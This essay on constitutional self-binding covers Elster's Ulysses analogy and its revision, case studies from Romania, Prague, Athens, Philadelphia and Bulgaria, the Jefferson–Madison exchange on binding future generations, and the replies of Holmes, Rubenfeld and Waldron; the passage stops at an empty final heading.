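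Romania's constituent assembly, which was also its ordinary legislature, created a constitutional court in 1991 but let parliament overrule it by a two-thirds majority. The rule restricted judges and small majorities but left large majorities free. The deputies were avoiding limits on themselves more than imposing them on others. The rule also let them bypass the voters. A formal amendment required a referendum, but, as Elster points out, parliament could change the constitution "by the backdoor" by overruling the court.

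The Romanian framers were more willing to restrict others when it came to property. Their constitution presumes that people have acquired their property legally. In September 1991 the Czechoslovak government had decided that anyone bidding for a state-owned business must prove where the money came from, to keep out fortunes that Communist officials had amassed illegally. Elster thinks the Romanian clause was probably meant to prevent a similar measure. In his earlier essay, however, he had conceded that his evidence of such motives in Romania was indirect and his conclusion conjectural.

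### Restraint and self-dealing in Prague

Czech politicians provide some of the clearest cases of both self-restraint and self-dealing. After the fall of Communism, Václav Havel and his advisers in the Civic Forum movement wrote the law for electing Czechoslovakia's constituent assembly. Havel preferred a majority system because it would let people vote for individuals instead of parties, and it would also have allowed Civic Forum to sweep the elections. But he chose proportional representation so that every political tendency, including the Communists, would have seats. One of his associates told Elster that they were "winners that accepted a degree of self-limitation".

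The people who wrote this law knew their own side would win fewer seats under it. The decision turned out badly. Elster later wrote that the Communist deputies, especially those from Slovakia, had ended up wrecking the constitution-making instead of taking part in it.

Elster counts the 1992 Czech constitution's ban on government control of the central bank as self-binding, since the ministers came from the majority that passed it. Constitutional bans of this kind are unusual, and most countries protect their central banks by ordinary law or custom. Norway's law lets the government give the bank instructions but requires the government to inform parliament when it does, which makes interference possible but embarrassing.

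Elster quotes no Czech debates about the rule. In his 2011 lectures he gives another reason for independent central banks, which is that they stop governments from using monetary policy to win elections. A party that expects to lose office one day might want such a bank to restrain its opponents. The clause would read the same whatever the party's motive, and it would restrain either side whenever it governed.

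In other matters, the same framers served their own interests. They gave members of parliament such broad immunity from prosecution that, as Elster put it, they used the constitution to get rid of traffic penalties. They also promised Czech members of the federal parliament seats in a new Senate to win their votes for dissolving the federation. The constitution created the Senate, but the promise was worth little because only the framers could carry it out. They went back on it, according to Elster, to avoid sharing public attention with rivals. Three years after the constitution was adopted, no Senate elections had been held or scheduled.

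### Athens

In classical Athens, any citizen could prosecute the proposer of a decree on the ground that it violated the laws, even after the assembly had voted for it. The prosecutor's sworn statement suspended the decree until the trial. Several hundred jurors, drawn by lot from the citizens, heard the case. If they convicted, the decree was void and the proposer had to pay a fine. After a year, a court could no longer punish the proposer but could still annul the decree.

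The earliest known prosecution dates from 415 BC, and no surviving source records who introduced the procedure or why, so we cannot know whether its makers meant to bind themselves. Its effects, however, were closer to self-binding than those of most modern arrangements, because the citizens who voted in the assembly also served on the juries, and any of them could propose a decree and be prosecuted for it. The procedure is also one of the few constitutional devices that work by penalty, although the penalty fell on the proposer and not on the thousands who had voted with him.

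The Athenians could undo a limit they had placed on themselves. Thucydides relates that in 411 BC the men who were planning an oligarchy first had the assembly allow anyone to propose anything without fear of prosecution. The assembly then agreed to hand over power to a council of four hundred.

Athens later had its permanent laws made by panels of lawgivers chosen by lot from the citizens who turned up on the day. Elster regards them as a rare example of lawmakers chosen without regard to party, which he considers unthinkable today.

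### Property at Philadelphia

The American framers met behind closed doors in 1787, so we know more about their private reasoning than about that of the French. Elster observes that speakers in the French assembly, who had an audience, always appealed to the public interest, while Madison's notes from Philadelphia record hard bargaining as well as fine arguments. Attempts to bind others are therefore easier to detect among the Americans, but that does not prove the Americans made more of them.

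Some framers said openly whom they wanted to restrain. Gouverneur Morris wanted an upper house and a strong executive veto to stop the lower house from issuing paper money, handing out favours to the people and cancelling debts. Madison defended the veto as a protection for minorities against an unjust majority. Morris also expected the country soon to "abound with mechanics & manufacturers" who depended on their employers for bread, and he warned that people without property would sell their votes to the rich. Most of the people he wanted to keep from voting had not yet been born or had not yet arrived in the country. Elster reads his wish to exclude them as an attempt to lock in the future.

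Other delegates tried to persuade their colleagues that they were legislating for their own families. Elbridge Gerry wanted to limit the number of new states so they could never outnumber the Atlantic states. Roger Sherman replied that the delegates' children and grandchildren were as likely to live in the new states as in the old. George Mason argued that however rich the delegates were, some of their descendants would soon be poor, so even a selfish man should protect the rights of the poor.

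Madison also described the constitution in a way that fits the story of Ulysses. He said that democratic communities, like individuals, may know their own weakness and want friends to protect them from their passions. Elster compares this to a similar claim by Lally-Tollendal in Paris. But Madison was speaking for people who had not asked for this protection, and he had also defended the veto as a way to protect minorities.

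Elster has since argued that the framers were themselves acting from passion when they devised restraints against it. He believes that Shays' Rebellion, an uprising of indebted farmers in Massachusetts in 1786–87, frightened them, and that they blamed democracy for trouble that speculators in war bonds had caused. Jefferson complained that they were "setting up a kite" (a kind of hawk) "to keep the hen-yard in order". Elster admits that few scholars share his view and that he is not a professional historian.

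Elster concludes that the interests of the states mattered much more than the delegates' own finances. Four delegates, by one historian's account, worked hard for the interests in which they had invested, but many who held state or federal debt voted against their own financial interest.

### Bulgaria's majority

Bulgaria's constitution of 1991 is a clearer case of framers restricting others. Ethnic Bulgarians controlled the assembly that wrote it, and they used it to bar the Turkish minority, which they distrusted, from forming its own political party. They were willing to promise rights in general, and declared fundamental rights irrevocable, but they would not give up their power over this minority.

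Elster is certain that prejudice played a part in this. He is more cautious about Slovakia's restrictions on the Hungarian language and about Baltic rules that kept many Russian speakers from voting. He distinguishes prejudice from emotions such as anger, which arise in response to an event and soon fade.

Framers can be prejudiced against people they have had no contact with. Norway's constitution of 1814, which Elster calls the most liberal in Europe at the time, barred Jews and Jesuits from the country although neither group lived there. The framers were relying on ideas common in Europe. Norway repealed the clause on Jews in 1851 but kept the one on Jesuits until 1956.

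### Rules for their own debates

Assemblies also make rules for their own proceedings. These may be the purest cases of self-binding, since the people who make a rule must obey it themselves a few days later, though they often fail to.

In late July 1789 the French assembly decided not to discuss a proposal on the day it was made, unless it judged the matter urgent, and to require three separate days of discussion for constitutional and legislative proposals. On the night of 4 August it ignored these rules and virtually abolished feudalism in one sitting. When a deputy complained, others answered that a surge of patriotism does not need three days. Norway's framers did something similar in 1814. On 12 April they required a day's notice for any new subject, but on 16 April they took up a proposal and passed it the same day.

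The Polish parliament was calmer but no more constrained. In 1992 its lower house needed a two-thirds majority to reject the Senate's changes to a constitutional law. While passing a short interim constitution, the lower house altered its own rules so that the Senate's changes failed unless two-thirds voted for them. It then voted them down.

The delegates at Philadelphia kept the most important rule they made for themselves. They agreed at the start to debate in secret because, as Madison later explained, men who have taken a position in public feel obliged to stick to it. Elster says they preempted passion rather than conquering it. The rule may have lasted partly because nobody needed to break it to win a vote. By contrast, a majority in a hurry gains immediately from dropping a rule that requires delay, and it already has the votes to do so.

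### Assemblies that disband and assemblies that stay

In his later research, Elster tries to explain when framers restrain themselves. He sorts their motives into reason, interest and passion. He defines reason as an impartial concern for rights and the long-term public good. Interest can be personal, such as a wish to avoid prosecution, or shared by a group, such as a party that wants an electoral system in its favour. It can also be institutional, which matters most for self-binding because an assembly that goes on to govern must live with the limits it sets.

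In 1995 Elster compared this idea with the new constitutions of Eastern Europe, all of which came from assemblies that were also ordinary legislatures. He found it mostly right:

| If institutional interest prevails | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament is strong, and the executive and courts are weak | Presidents are weak outside Poland; parliament can overrule the court in Poland and Romania | Constitutional courts are strong in the other countries; Hungary also made it harder for parliament to remove a government |
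| The new parliament has as many chambers as the assembly | Poland and Romania have two; Hungary, Slovakia and Bulgaria have one | The Czech Republic, because of the promised Senate |
| Presidents who take part seek a strong presidency | Wałęsa in Poland and Havel in Czechoslovakia | None |
| Parliament can amend the constitution without a referendum or a second parliament | Most countries | Romania, though parliament can overrule the court instead |

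In Elster's earlier examples, the assemblies that wrote the French constitutions of 1848 and 1946 and the Polish constitution of 1921 also legislated, and they put few checks on the legislature. The American convention of 1787, the Norwegian assembly of 1814 and the West German assembly of 1948–49 wrote a constitution and then disbanded. Elster thinks assemblies that disband are less likely to favour the legislature. He attributes the difference partly to vanity, since people tend to believe an institution is good because they belong to it.

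Delegates also have less reason to keep their promises to each other in an assembly that disbands. At Philadelphia, the large states accepted equal representation in the Senate in return for denying it power over money bills. The Senate later got the right to amend those bills anyway.

Tom Ginsburg, Zachary Elkins and Justin Blount looked for the same tendency in a much larger set of constitutions and did not find it. Elster questioned how they had classified their cases. For example, they had included 33 constitutions of the Dominican Republic, four of which the dictator Rafael Trujillo had enacted. His complaint is fair, but it does not show that a better classification would prove him right.

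Elster's evidence comes almost entirely from Europe and North America, and he chose many cases because they illustrate a mechanism well. He concedes that historical knowledge of constituent assemblies is mostly anecdotal, so it can suggest causes without showing how much they matter overall. *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, published in the same volume as his essay on the channels of constitution-making, draws on data about how countries adopted 460 of the 899 national constitutions promulgated between 1789 and 2005. Such data can show whether a legislature or a special assembly took part, but not whether the people who voted for a clause expected it to restrain them.

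Elster recommends that specially convened assemblies write constitutions, because sitting legislators would be tempted to favour themselves. Such assemblies would probably make constitutions more impartial, but they would also leave less room for self-binding. Sitting legislators can limit their own powers, even though they have more reason not to. Delegates who go home afterwards will not hold the powers they have limited, so most of the restraints they write fall on other people.

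Some delegates go on to hold office under the constitution they write. At Philadelphia, Benjamin Franklin pointed out that several of the younger delegates would probably become senators. He proposed that senators receive no salary, so that nobody could accuse the delegates of having "carved out places" for themselves. The convention rejected his motion by six votes to five.

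## Whether later generations are the same self: Jefferson, Madison and Holmes

A delegate who later becomes a senator lives under rules he helped to write. Within a lifetime, though, all the framers are dead, and the powers they regulated belong to successors who had no say in the rules. Americans can still say that "we" bound ourselves in 1787, but this is literally true only if "we" refers to something that existed then and still exists. Ulysses clearly bound himself, because he was the same person when he gave the order and when he was tied to the mast. If a people does not last in the way a person does, every constitution binds others once its framers have died, even if they sincerely meant to restrain themselves.

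### Jefferson's nineteen years

*Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (6 September 1789) asks whether one generation has a right to bind another. Jefferson believed that nobody had raised the question before, but Rubenfeld's *The Moment and the Millennium* (1998) shows that several people had. About thirty years before the letter, the French economist Turgot had complained that charitable foundations let dead donors rule the living. In 1787 the American writer Noah Webster had argued that his generation could no more legislate for later ones than for "a nation in Asia". Jefferson's contribution was to calculate when the authority of the dead expires.

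Jefferson started from a principle he thought self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take what it produces without owning it outright. A man's claim to his land, he argued, ends when he dies. His children or creditors may receive it, but only because the law of their society gives it to them. He has no natural right to burden the land with debts after his death. If he had, he could spend the income of several generations in his lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead.

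Jefferson then extended his argument from one man to a whole society, whose rights he took to be the sum of its members' rights. He noticed that a society can order a dead landowner's heir to pay the landowner's debts, but when a whole generation dies, no higher authority remains to give the next one such an order. He concluded that each generation stands to the next as one independent nation to another.

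To find out how long a generation lasts, he first imagined people who all come of age at 21 on the same day and all die together 34 years later. At 21 they may borrow for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for one. In a real population people die and come of age every day, so he looked instead for the date by which most of the adults alive at the time of the contract would be dead. The naturalist Buffon had published a table of the ages at which 23,994 people died. Jefferson supposed a society in which that many people are born every year and die at those ages:

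| Quantity | Jefferson's figure |
|---|---|
| Births each year | 23,994 |
| People alive at any time | 617,703 |
| People reaching 21 each year | 10,675 |
| People over 21 alive at any time | 348,417 |
| Time until half of those adults are dead | 18 years 8 months |

Jefferson rounded the last figure up to 19 years and concluded that not even the whole nation assembled could validly extend a debt beyond that term. He imagined that Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest took all the income from French land. He argued that the living French would not have to hand over their country to the Genoese, because their right to the soil came from nature, not from their predecessors.

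Jefferson applied the same reasoning to laws. He argued that government deals with persons and property, and that both belong to the living. He concluded that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it longer is "an act of force and not of right".

Jefferson foresaw the reply that later generations are free anyway, since they can repeal what they dislike. He answered that repeal is difficult because representation is unequal, factions capture the public councils, bribery corrupts them, and various checks stand in the way of any proposal. When a law stays in force until repealed, its opponents have to gather the votes to end it, whereas if it lapsed, its supporters would have to gather the votes to renew it. Requiring 67 votes out of 100 for repeal makes the opponents' burden much heavier, but Jefferson's complaint applies even where 51 are enough.

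The arithmetic helps Jefferson less than it seems to. A man who turns 21 the day after a vote must obey the new law until he is nearly 40, although he had no part in passing it. In Jefferson's imaginary society, about 3% of adults die and are replaced by new ones each year. If only 51% of adults voted for the law, and they die at the same rate as everyone else, they will be less than half of the living adults after about eight months. Jefferson gets 19 years only by counting the 49% who voted against the law among those whose survival keeps it valid.

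### Madison's objections

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison called Jefferson's idea a great one but explained why he doubted it. He divided public acts into constitutions, laws that contain a bargain the legislature cannot revoke, and ordinary laws, and he raised different objections for each.

Madison's objections to revising constitutions at fixed dates were practical. A government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, which he thought useful even to the most rational government. Regular revision would also create factions that might not otherwise exist. And if a government had to be actively renewed by a certain date, an accident or a quarrel might leave the country without one.

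Madison disputed the principle itself when it came to bargains, and above all debts. He argued that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. The dead improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. Some debts also serve the unborn as much as the living, such as those a nation takes on to fight off a conquest whose evils would last for generations. He thought the American debt of his own day might have been incurred mainly for posterity. His test was whether a generation had left its successors at least as much as it charged them, though he admitted that few national debts would pass.

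On ordinary laws, Madison returned to practical objections. Most property rights depend on such laws, and if the laws lapsed, people who wanted to keep the old distribution of property would fight those who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and the uncertainty would discourage steady work and favour the shrewd over everyone else. Jefferson feared that oppression would persist because obstacles can stop a majority from repealing a bad law. Madison replied that the same obstacles can stop a majority from renewing a good one, and he feared that this would produce anarchy.

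This is a good reason to let laws continue until someone changes them, but it doesn't justify entrenchment, which makes laws harder to change than they were to pass.

Madison saw no way out of these difficulties except the accepted doctrine of tacit assent, which holds that people agree to established laws if they do not openly dissent. He added that Jefferson needed the doctrine too, because a majority has no natural right to bind a minority. It can do so only because people once agreed, for convenience, to let majorities decide, and in strict theory that agreement had to be unanimous. Someone who comes of age later took no part in it, so unless his silence counts as assent, society would need his express consent to majority rule before a majority could bind him. Jefferson's 19-year limit rests on the will of a majority, so his argument that inherited rules expire depended on the inherited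 rule that majorities decide.

Tacit assent may explain why successors should obey the constitution, but on Elster's criteria it does not make the constitution their own act. The argument from improvements is more promising because it does not require later generations to be the same self as the founders. A woman who inherits a house with a mortgage must pay the mortgage or give up the house, although she didn't borrow the money. If successors have a similar obligation, it comes from inheriting the improvements.

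### The paradox of democracy

In Elster's paradox of democracy, each generation wants to bind its successors without being bound by its predecessors. Only the first generation can do both. If every generation is to have the same rights, all of them must give up one or the other. Jefferson gave up the power to bind successors, while Madison gave up freedom from predecessors, at least where they had left their successors more than they took from them. Elster's own view in 1979 was close to Jefferson's.

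Jefferson did not keep strictly to his own principle that laws should expire after 19 years. He wanted France to declare in its new constitution that neither the legislature nor the nation could contract a debt lasting more than 19 years. If the declaration itself expired after 19 years, as his principle required, the next generation could borrow at the expense of the one after it. Preventing that would take a permanent declaration, with which the France of 1789 would bind every later generation that wanted to borrow for longer.

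### Holmes's argument

Holmes discussed both the paradox and the Ulysses comparison in his 1988 essay. He began with the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe's question of why a nation that rests its laws on the consent of the governed would commit itself to an original agreement that is deliberately hard to change. The essay's epigraph is Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to give itself chains for the future. Holmes answered that many of these supposed chains are what allow a people to have a will.

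The first step, as Kis (2009) summarises it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, is that a collection of individuals is not a collective agent until its members have settled on some procedure for making decisions. A crowd in a square may hold a thousand opinions about a new bridge. Until they agree who may vote and how many votes are enough, they have no common decision, and no majority can claim to speak for them.

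The second step is that the procedure must remain stable. If people can reopen it whenever they lose, they will never finish arguing about how to decide. The Polish lower house did something close to this in 1992, when it changed its voting rule during a dispute with the Senate and then won under the new rule. Holmes concluded that framers who want later generations to be able to act together must keep them from revising the procedure too easily.

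Holmes compared constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, in a passage that Rothwell quotes. Grammar restricts what speakers can do with words, but without it they could not say anything that others would understand. Constitutional rules likewise restrict people but also "make participation possible". Such enabling rules create the power to do something. Holmes applied the idea even to the separation of powers, which people usually describe as a limit on government, because dividing the work among different bodies also lets each specialise and do it better.

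The last step extends the argument to successors. A generation that inherits a working procedure can start at once on taxes, schools or war, instead of first having to found a state, which may take years or fail. The inherited rules therefore give successors more freedom, even though the successors did not choose them. Kis points out that this reasoning would hold even if the successors were perfectly rational. It does not require the cognitive asymmetry of the Sirens story, so Elster's objection that society has no governing part does not apply.

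The first two steps are the most effective reply to Jefferson. He imagined the living as masters of their own affairs who happened to be under old laws. But if all laws lapsed on the same day, the living would not be masters of anything, because they would have no way to form a common will. They could not even vote on a new voting rule without already having one. Madison had raised the same difficulty in his remarks on majority rule and on the risk of an interregnum, and Holmes developed it into a general theory of what constitutions are for.

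The idea that giving something up can increase one's power gives more support to the Ulysses comparison. Without the ropes, Ulysses could not have heard the song and lived. Similarly, a people that gives up the option of reopening its procedure after every defeat gains the ability to decide. But the comparison with grammar fits Ulysses badly, because self-binding takes away an option. The ropes stopped Ulysses from swimming to the Sirens, which he could have done before, whereas a crowd without a procedure has no collective power to lose. Waldron later objected that settling on a procedure is not precommitment at all.

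### Two clauses

The enabling argument applies more to some clauses than to others. For example, a constitution might let a 100-member assembly pass bills by a majority of those present, but forbid it to issue paper money. George Mason declined to support such a ban at Philadelphia.

If we delete the voting clause without replacing it, the assembly stops working. Sixty members vote for a new road and forty against, but the forty say that such an expensive project needs two thirds. Another vote cannot settle the dispute, because the members disagree about how many votes are enough. The sixty may still get their road by bargaining or by force, but the assembly has not decided to build it. Restoring the clause gives the members the power to decide as an assembly, which they lacked without it.

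If we delete the ban on paper money instead, the members meet, debate and vote as before, and can now issue paper money too. Restoring the ban takes away that option. They may be better off without it, since lenders might charge a state less if it cannot print money to pay them. That benefit comes from making a promise credible, as with an independent central bank, and has nothing to do with the comparison with grammar. Near the beginning of his essay Holmes quotes Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1943 that a bill of rights is meant to withdraw certain subjects from political controversy. Jackson's description fits the ban much better than it fits the voting clause.

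A defender of Holmes can reply that some bans protect the procedure itself. If a government may censor its opponents, voters cannot make an informed choice, so a ban on censorship looks more like a voting rule than like a ban on paper money. Rothwell calls this the democratic precondition argument and finds versions of it in several writers. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that rules that make democracy possible do not constrain it as rules imposed from outside would. Rothwell objects that the argument depends on what one thinks democracy is. The more someone thinks it involves beyond majority rule, the more rights they will count as preconditions.

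Even on a generous view, some clauses are not procedural. Rubenfeld grants that judges can read free speech as a protection for public debate, but he points out that the American constitution also commits the country to banning slavery and to equal protection of the laws. American legislatures could vote perfectly well while slavery was legal. The ban on slavery plainly deserves its place in the constitution because slavery is wrong.

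For the voting clause, the argument shows that an assembly must have some voting rule, but it seldom shows which one. Simple majority and two thirds would both let the 100 members decide about the road, but with different results. Kis offers the comparison of descent, which a society must trace through either the father or the mother, though it hardly matters which. He thinks political procedures are rarely so interchangeable. For example, he argues that an elected assembly is more likely than a popular vote to reach correct decisions on complex questions, because a single voter among millions gains almost nothing by studying the matter, whereas representatives do so for a living. Framers who choose one of these procedures also rule out some of the decisions that the other would have allowed.

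Framers who want to bind others can take advantage of this. In Elster's example, 51 framers require 67 votes for repeal because that would frustrate a later majority of 66. They could defend the rule with Holmes's argument, since it is a rule about counting votes and tells the assembly how to decide. But a rule requiring 51 votes would do that equally well, so the need for a settled procedure can't explain why they required sixteen more.

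### A people that lasts

If Holmes's argument covers only part of a constitution, one might defend the rest by claiming that the people who made it and the people who live under it are the same people. Rothwell illustrates this view with a passage from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each member of a team can speak of its victory or defeat as his own, even if he played badly or argued against the tactics. Dworkin wrote that an outvoted citizen who is a genuine member of a political community can likewise say that "its act is in some pertinent sense my act". Applying this idea to constitutions requires extending it from teammates to predecessors, as supporters do when they say that "we" won the cup in a year before they were born.

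Rubenfeld makes the best case for this extension, because he begins by attacking Jefferson's alternative, which lets a generation bind itself for 19 years. Suppose the majority changes its mind the day after a vote. If the vote still binds it, that must be because a generation is a single body that persists from day to day. A nation could persist from century to century in the same way. If a nation is not a self over time, neither is a generation, and Jefferson can't explain why any law should last even a day. The calculation from Jefferson's table strengthens the point, since a law's actual supporters may be a minority of living adults within a year.

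From there Rubenfeld argues that nobody governs himself from moment to moment. People live through long undertakings, such as a career or raising a child, and they are free partly because they can set their own commitments and keep them when their mood changes. A nation governs itself in the same way, by writing down commitments and living up to them over time. On this account a constitution does not express the will of the people at any one moment, in 1789 or now, and the founders' intentions do not settle its meaning. In 1873 the Supreme Court allowed Illinois to keep women out of the legal profession, which was probably what most people had expected when they ratified the Fourteenth Amendment five years earlier. Rubenfeld still thinks the decision betrayed the amendment, because the country had resolved never again to allow the laws that had shut black people out of ordinary occupations,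 and the arguments for shutting out women were of the same kind.

This gives later generations a real part in the constitution, because they have to work out what it commits them to. Rubenfeld also admits that a people can change so much that it no longer recognises its old commitments, and he counts that as a possible failure of self-government. He says he has no room in the essay to argue for even one of his general propositions about freedom and time.

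His reply to Jefferson is sound, but it proves less than he needs. It shows that anyone who accepts law at all must accept some authority of the past over the present, but not that this authority comes from being the same self. Someone who keeps a promise he made twenty years ago can remember making it, and he could have refused. Citizens who live under a clause from 1789 did not make it, and sharing a country with the people who did is not consent. Most citizens were born into their country, unlike a footballer, who chose to join his team and can leave it.

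If every act of the community is an act of each of its members, as the team comparison can suggest, then Bulgaria's ethnic Turks barred themselves when the country banned a Turkish party. Dworkin could reply that he meant only genuine members, and that people whom the majority treats in this way are not full members. Kis draws that distinction explicitly. In his view, a community governs itself only so far as it treats its members as equals, and where it does not, it splits into one group that rules and another that obeys. This is a better test than membership alone, but it concerns how a constitution treats people, and a constitution could treat people very well even if they had no part in making it.

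Rothwell accepts that inherited constitutional limits are undemocratic, and thinks this is their purpose. Even if one doesn't go that far, the argument depends little on whether later generations are the same self as the founders. When an old clause has authority over the living, they can usually give some other reason for it: they need a settled procedure, they have received a benefit that justifies the burden, or the clause forbids a great wrong.

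### Benefit and authorship

Holmes's 1988 essay answered the older Ulysses model, and he did not comment on Elster's change of mind until 2012, in a chapter on why elites accept limits on their power. But the essay also qualifies Elster's later claim that framers bind others. That claim can sound like an accusation, and it is one when a propertied majority restricts the voters it fears. Framers who leave their successors a fair and workable way of voting also restrict people who had no say in it, but those people would have good reason to adopt a similar rule if they had none.

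Elster's point about who did the binding still holds. Successors can make an inherited rule their own by deciding to keep it, and under Jefferson's scheme each generation would have had to make that decision or lose the rule. That would have brought the periodic uncertainty Madison feared, and the United States did not adopt the scheme. Holmes's comparison with grammar fits what happened instead. Children learn their first language from people who spoke it before them, and its rules let them say things they otherwise could not, but they did not make those rules or agree to them.

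## Waldron's objection that disagreement is not weakness of will

Even if a people lasted as one self from its founding to the present day, its earlier decisions would not automatically have authority over its later ones, because even a single person can change her mind for good reasons. Waldron (1998) made this the centre of his attack on the Ulysses comparison in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, and he repeated the argument the next year in the twelfth chapter of *Law and Disagreement*. Ulysses knows before he reaches the Sirens that his wish to join them will be a lapse, whereas citizens who later reject an entrenched rule may have come to hold another reasonable view. In that case, the rule makes one side's victory permanent rather than protecting the people from themselves.

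### The drinker and the believer

Waldron compares two people who each ask a friend to keep a key. A man on his way to a party hands over his car keys and tells the friend not to return them if he gets drunk. At midnight he demands them, and the friend refuses.

The other is a religious believer who has long been torn between rival views of God. She decides in favour of faith in a personal God and wants to stop wavering. She locks up her library of theological books, gives a friend the key, and tells the friend never to return it, even if she asks. Some months later her doubts come back, and she asks for the key.

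The drinker's friend acts on the drinker's own judgment, which the drinker will hold again when sober. The believer's friend can't justify keeping the key this way, because the believer is as lucid now as when she locked the door and reached both views by thinking. Waldron argues that by keeping the key, the friend takes sides in a dispute between her earlier and present selves, each of which is entitled to an opinion.

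Even if the believer foresaw her doubts and decided in advance to treat them as temptations, as a monk might when he takes his vows, the friend could justify keeping the key only by deciding that the doubts really were temptations. Whether they were is much the same question the believer wants her books to help her answer.

The believer meets Elster's criteria for self-binding better than most framers do. She deliberately used an outside obstacle to prevent a later act of her own, and she meant to restrain only herself. Yet it is still doubtful whether her earlier decision should prevail.

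### A society that disagrees

In a society, different people hold the competing views at the same time. Suppose 55 citizens out of 100 think free speech covers racist insults and 45 think it does not. The 55 write their view into the constitution and require 67 votes to change it. The citizens keep arguing, and over ten years six of the 55 change their minds. Now 51 people want to let the legislature ban such insults, but they are 16 votes short of the number needed to amend the constitution.

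Nobody in this example has lost self-control. As Kis summarises the objection, the earlier and later majorities differ only in how opinions are distributed. We have no grounds for calling the first majority's opinion the community's genuine view and the second's a lapse.

Waldron writes that anyone who applies the story of Ulysses to a divided society of this sort "is an idiot". Rothwell reports the insult as aimed at anyone who thinks constitutional precommitment resembles the story, but Waldron's target is narrower. The remark comes on page 268 of *Law and Disagreement*, where he argues that good-faith disagreement is a pervasive and lasting part of politics. Ulysses is sure which of his wishes he stands by, whereas these citizens were divided when they voted and still are. The remark therefore does not cover a society that faces something like the Sirens, such as a sudden panic, which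 Waldron deals with separately.

Waldron also resists the assumption that a later majority will probably want to do something wicked, which he calls a predatory view of human nature. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, he argues that believing in rights should make us less inclined to hold this view, because calling someone a bearer of rights expresses some confidence in that person's ability to think morally. It would be odd, then, to trust people with rights but not let them decide what those rights are.

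Estlund, in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, points out that Waldron's argument requires disagreement to be reasonable, not merely to exist. A majority that wants to silence a minority out of hatred disagrees with that minority, but its view does not deserve the respect that Waldron asks for. When Waldron (2006) restated his case against judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws, he limited it to societies with democratic institutions and courts that work reasonably well, a general commitment to rights, and disagreement about what those rights are.

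Bulgaria in 1991 probably fails the third condition, because the majority was hostile to Turks. But the comparison with Ulysses still doesn't hold, since the same hostile majority wrote the constitution.

### What a people may choose

Waldron accepts that a people may give judges power over its laws. *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) quotes a passage in which he accepts that a people that wants constitutional rights should have them. But he denies that choosing this arrangement makes it democratic. If a people voted to try dictatorship, democratic principles might be a reason to let it, but "it would not follow that dictatorship is democratic". Popular sovereignty is a people's right to choose its form of government, and democracy is one of the forms it can choose.

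In a 1986 poll, 71% of British respondents said a bill of rights would improve their democracy. Ronald Dworkin had argued that if this support survived a long public debate, the democratic objection to the bill would defeat itself. On Waldron's distinction, such support would be a good reason to adopt the bill but would not settle whether Britain had become more democratic.

González-Ricoy thinks the distinction works only for political rights, such as the right to vote. An electoral law can be democratic even if nobody adopted it democratically, as in postwar Japan, and a popular vote to disenfranchise a minority is still undemocratic. Other rights, such as privacy or the right to use one's own language, do not define a form of government, and he argues that they are democratic because of how a people adopts them. This correction is fair, but it does not explain why a later majority with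 a different view of privacy should need more votes than the earlier one did.

### Panics, procedures and judges

Even a society that mostly disagrees in good faith may sometimes panic. Waldron replies that panics are short and that a delay is enough to deal with them. A legislature that had to pass certain laws twice, some months apart, would have time to calm down, and a simple majority could still decide. A rule requiring 67 votes out of 100 would block a majority of 66 even when it was calm.

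He is right that a short panic cannot justify a permanent obstacle, but delay also has weaknesses. The French assembly dropped its three-day rule on the night of 4 August 1789, when it most needed the rule. A delay is useful only if a hurried majority cannot easily waive it, so it needs at least a little entrenchment. Some fears also outlast any practical waiting period. The United States began to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1942 and kept many of them in camps for years. But the Supreme Court had the power to object to the removals and upheld them in 1944, so lasting panics are not a simple argument for courts either.

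Holmes argued that a people needs a settled procedure before it can decide anything. Waldron answers that settling on one is a "procedural pre-decision" and not "precommitment properly so-called". An assembly that adopts majority voting has not ruled out any road, tax or war, because whatever wins the vote is valid, whereas Ulysses ruled out a particular act. Waldron's distinction holds under the definition of precommitment he took from Elster's 1979 book.

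Another difficulty is that the sailors had exact orders, while judges must use their own judgment to apply abstract principles. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, adopted in 1982, did not mention same-sex couples. By early December 2004, courts in six provinces and Yukon had nevertheless held that its guarantee of equality entitled them to marry. The judges may well have been right, but they were not carrying out an order as the sailors were.

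Judges also disagree with one another, often along the same lines as everyone else, and they settle their disagreements by majority vote. When a question of rights goes to a court of nine, a majority therefore still decides it, but it is a majority of the judges rather than of voters or legislators.

### Legitimacy and motive

Waldron and Elster both deny that entrenchment is a society's self-control, but for different reasons. Waldron asks why people who disagree with an old decision should defer to it. Elster asks whom the framers were trying to restrain. The keys help to separate the two questions:

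| | The later wish is a lapse | The later wish is a reasonable change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| The maker restrains herself | A drinker hands over her car keys | A believer has herself locked out of her library |
| The maker restrains someone else | A host takes the keys from a drunken guest who never offered them | 51 framers entrench property rights against a later majority of 66 |

On motives, Elster claims that most constitutional rules belong in the bottom row, while Waldron claims that most disputes about those rules belong in the right-hand column. Either claim could be true without the other.

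Elster's claim about framers' motives and Waldron's objection don't depend on each other. If historians found sincere letters showing that most framers had wanted to restrain their own future conduct, Elster would be wrong about them, but the letters would have no more authority over people who now reasonably disagree than the believer's instructions have over her. If entrenched rights and strong courts turned out to protect people so reliably that even later majorities had good reason to accept them, Waldron would be wrong, but Elster could still be right that framers had created those courts to restrain their rivals. Hungary's Communist leaders, for example, insisted on a strong court in 1989 in case they lost the elections, but that motive doesn't make the court illegitimate.

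The argument from disagreement also leaves out one of Elster's reasons for self-binding. Kis observes that Waldron apparently sees only one reason for precommitment in the strict sense, which is that the later self will reason worse. But even perfectly clear-headed ministers may want an independent central bank to make their promise about inflation credible. Waldron's objection applies only if they sincerely think more inflation is acceptable in exchange for jobs, because the bank's independence then favours the other side of a real dispute.

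### Can a better procedure replace a wiser self?

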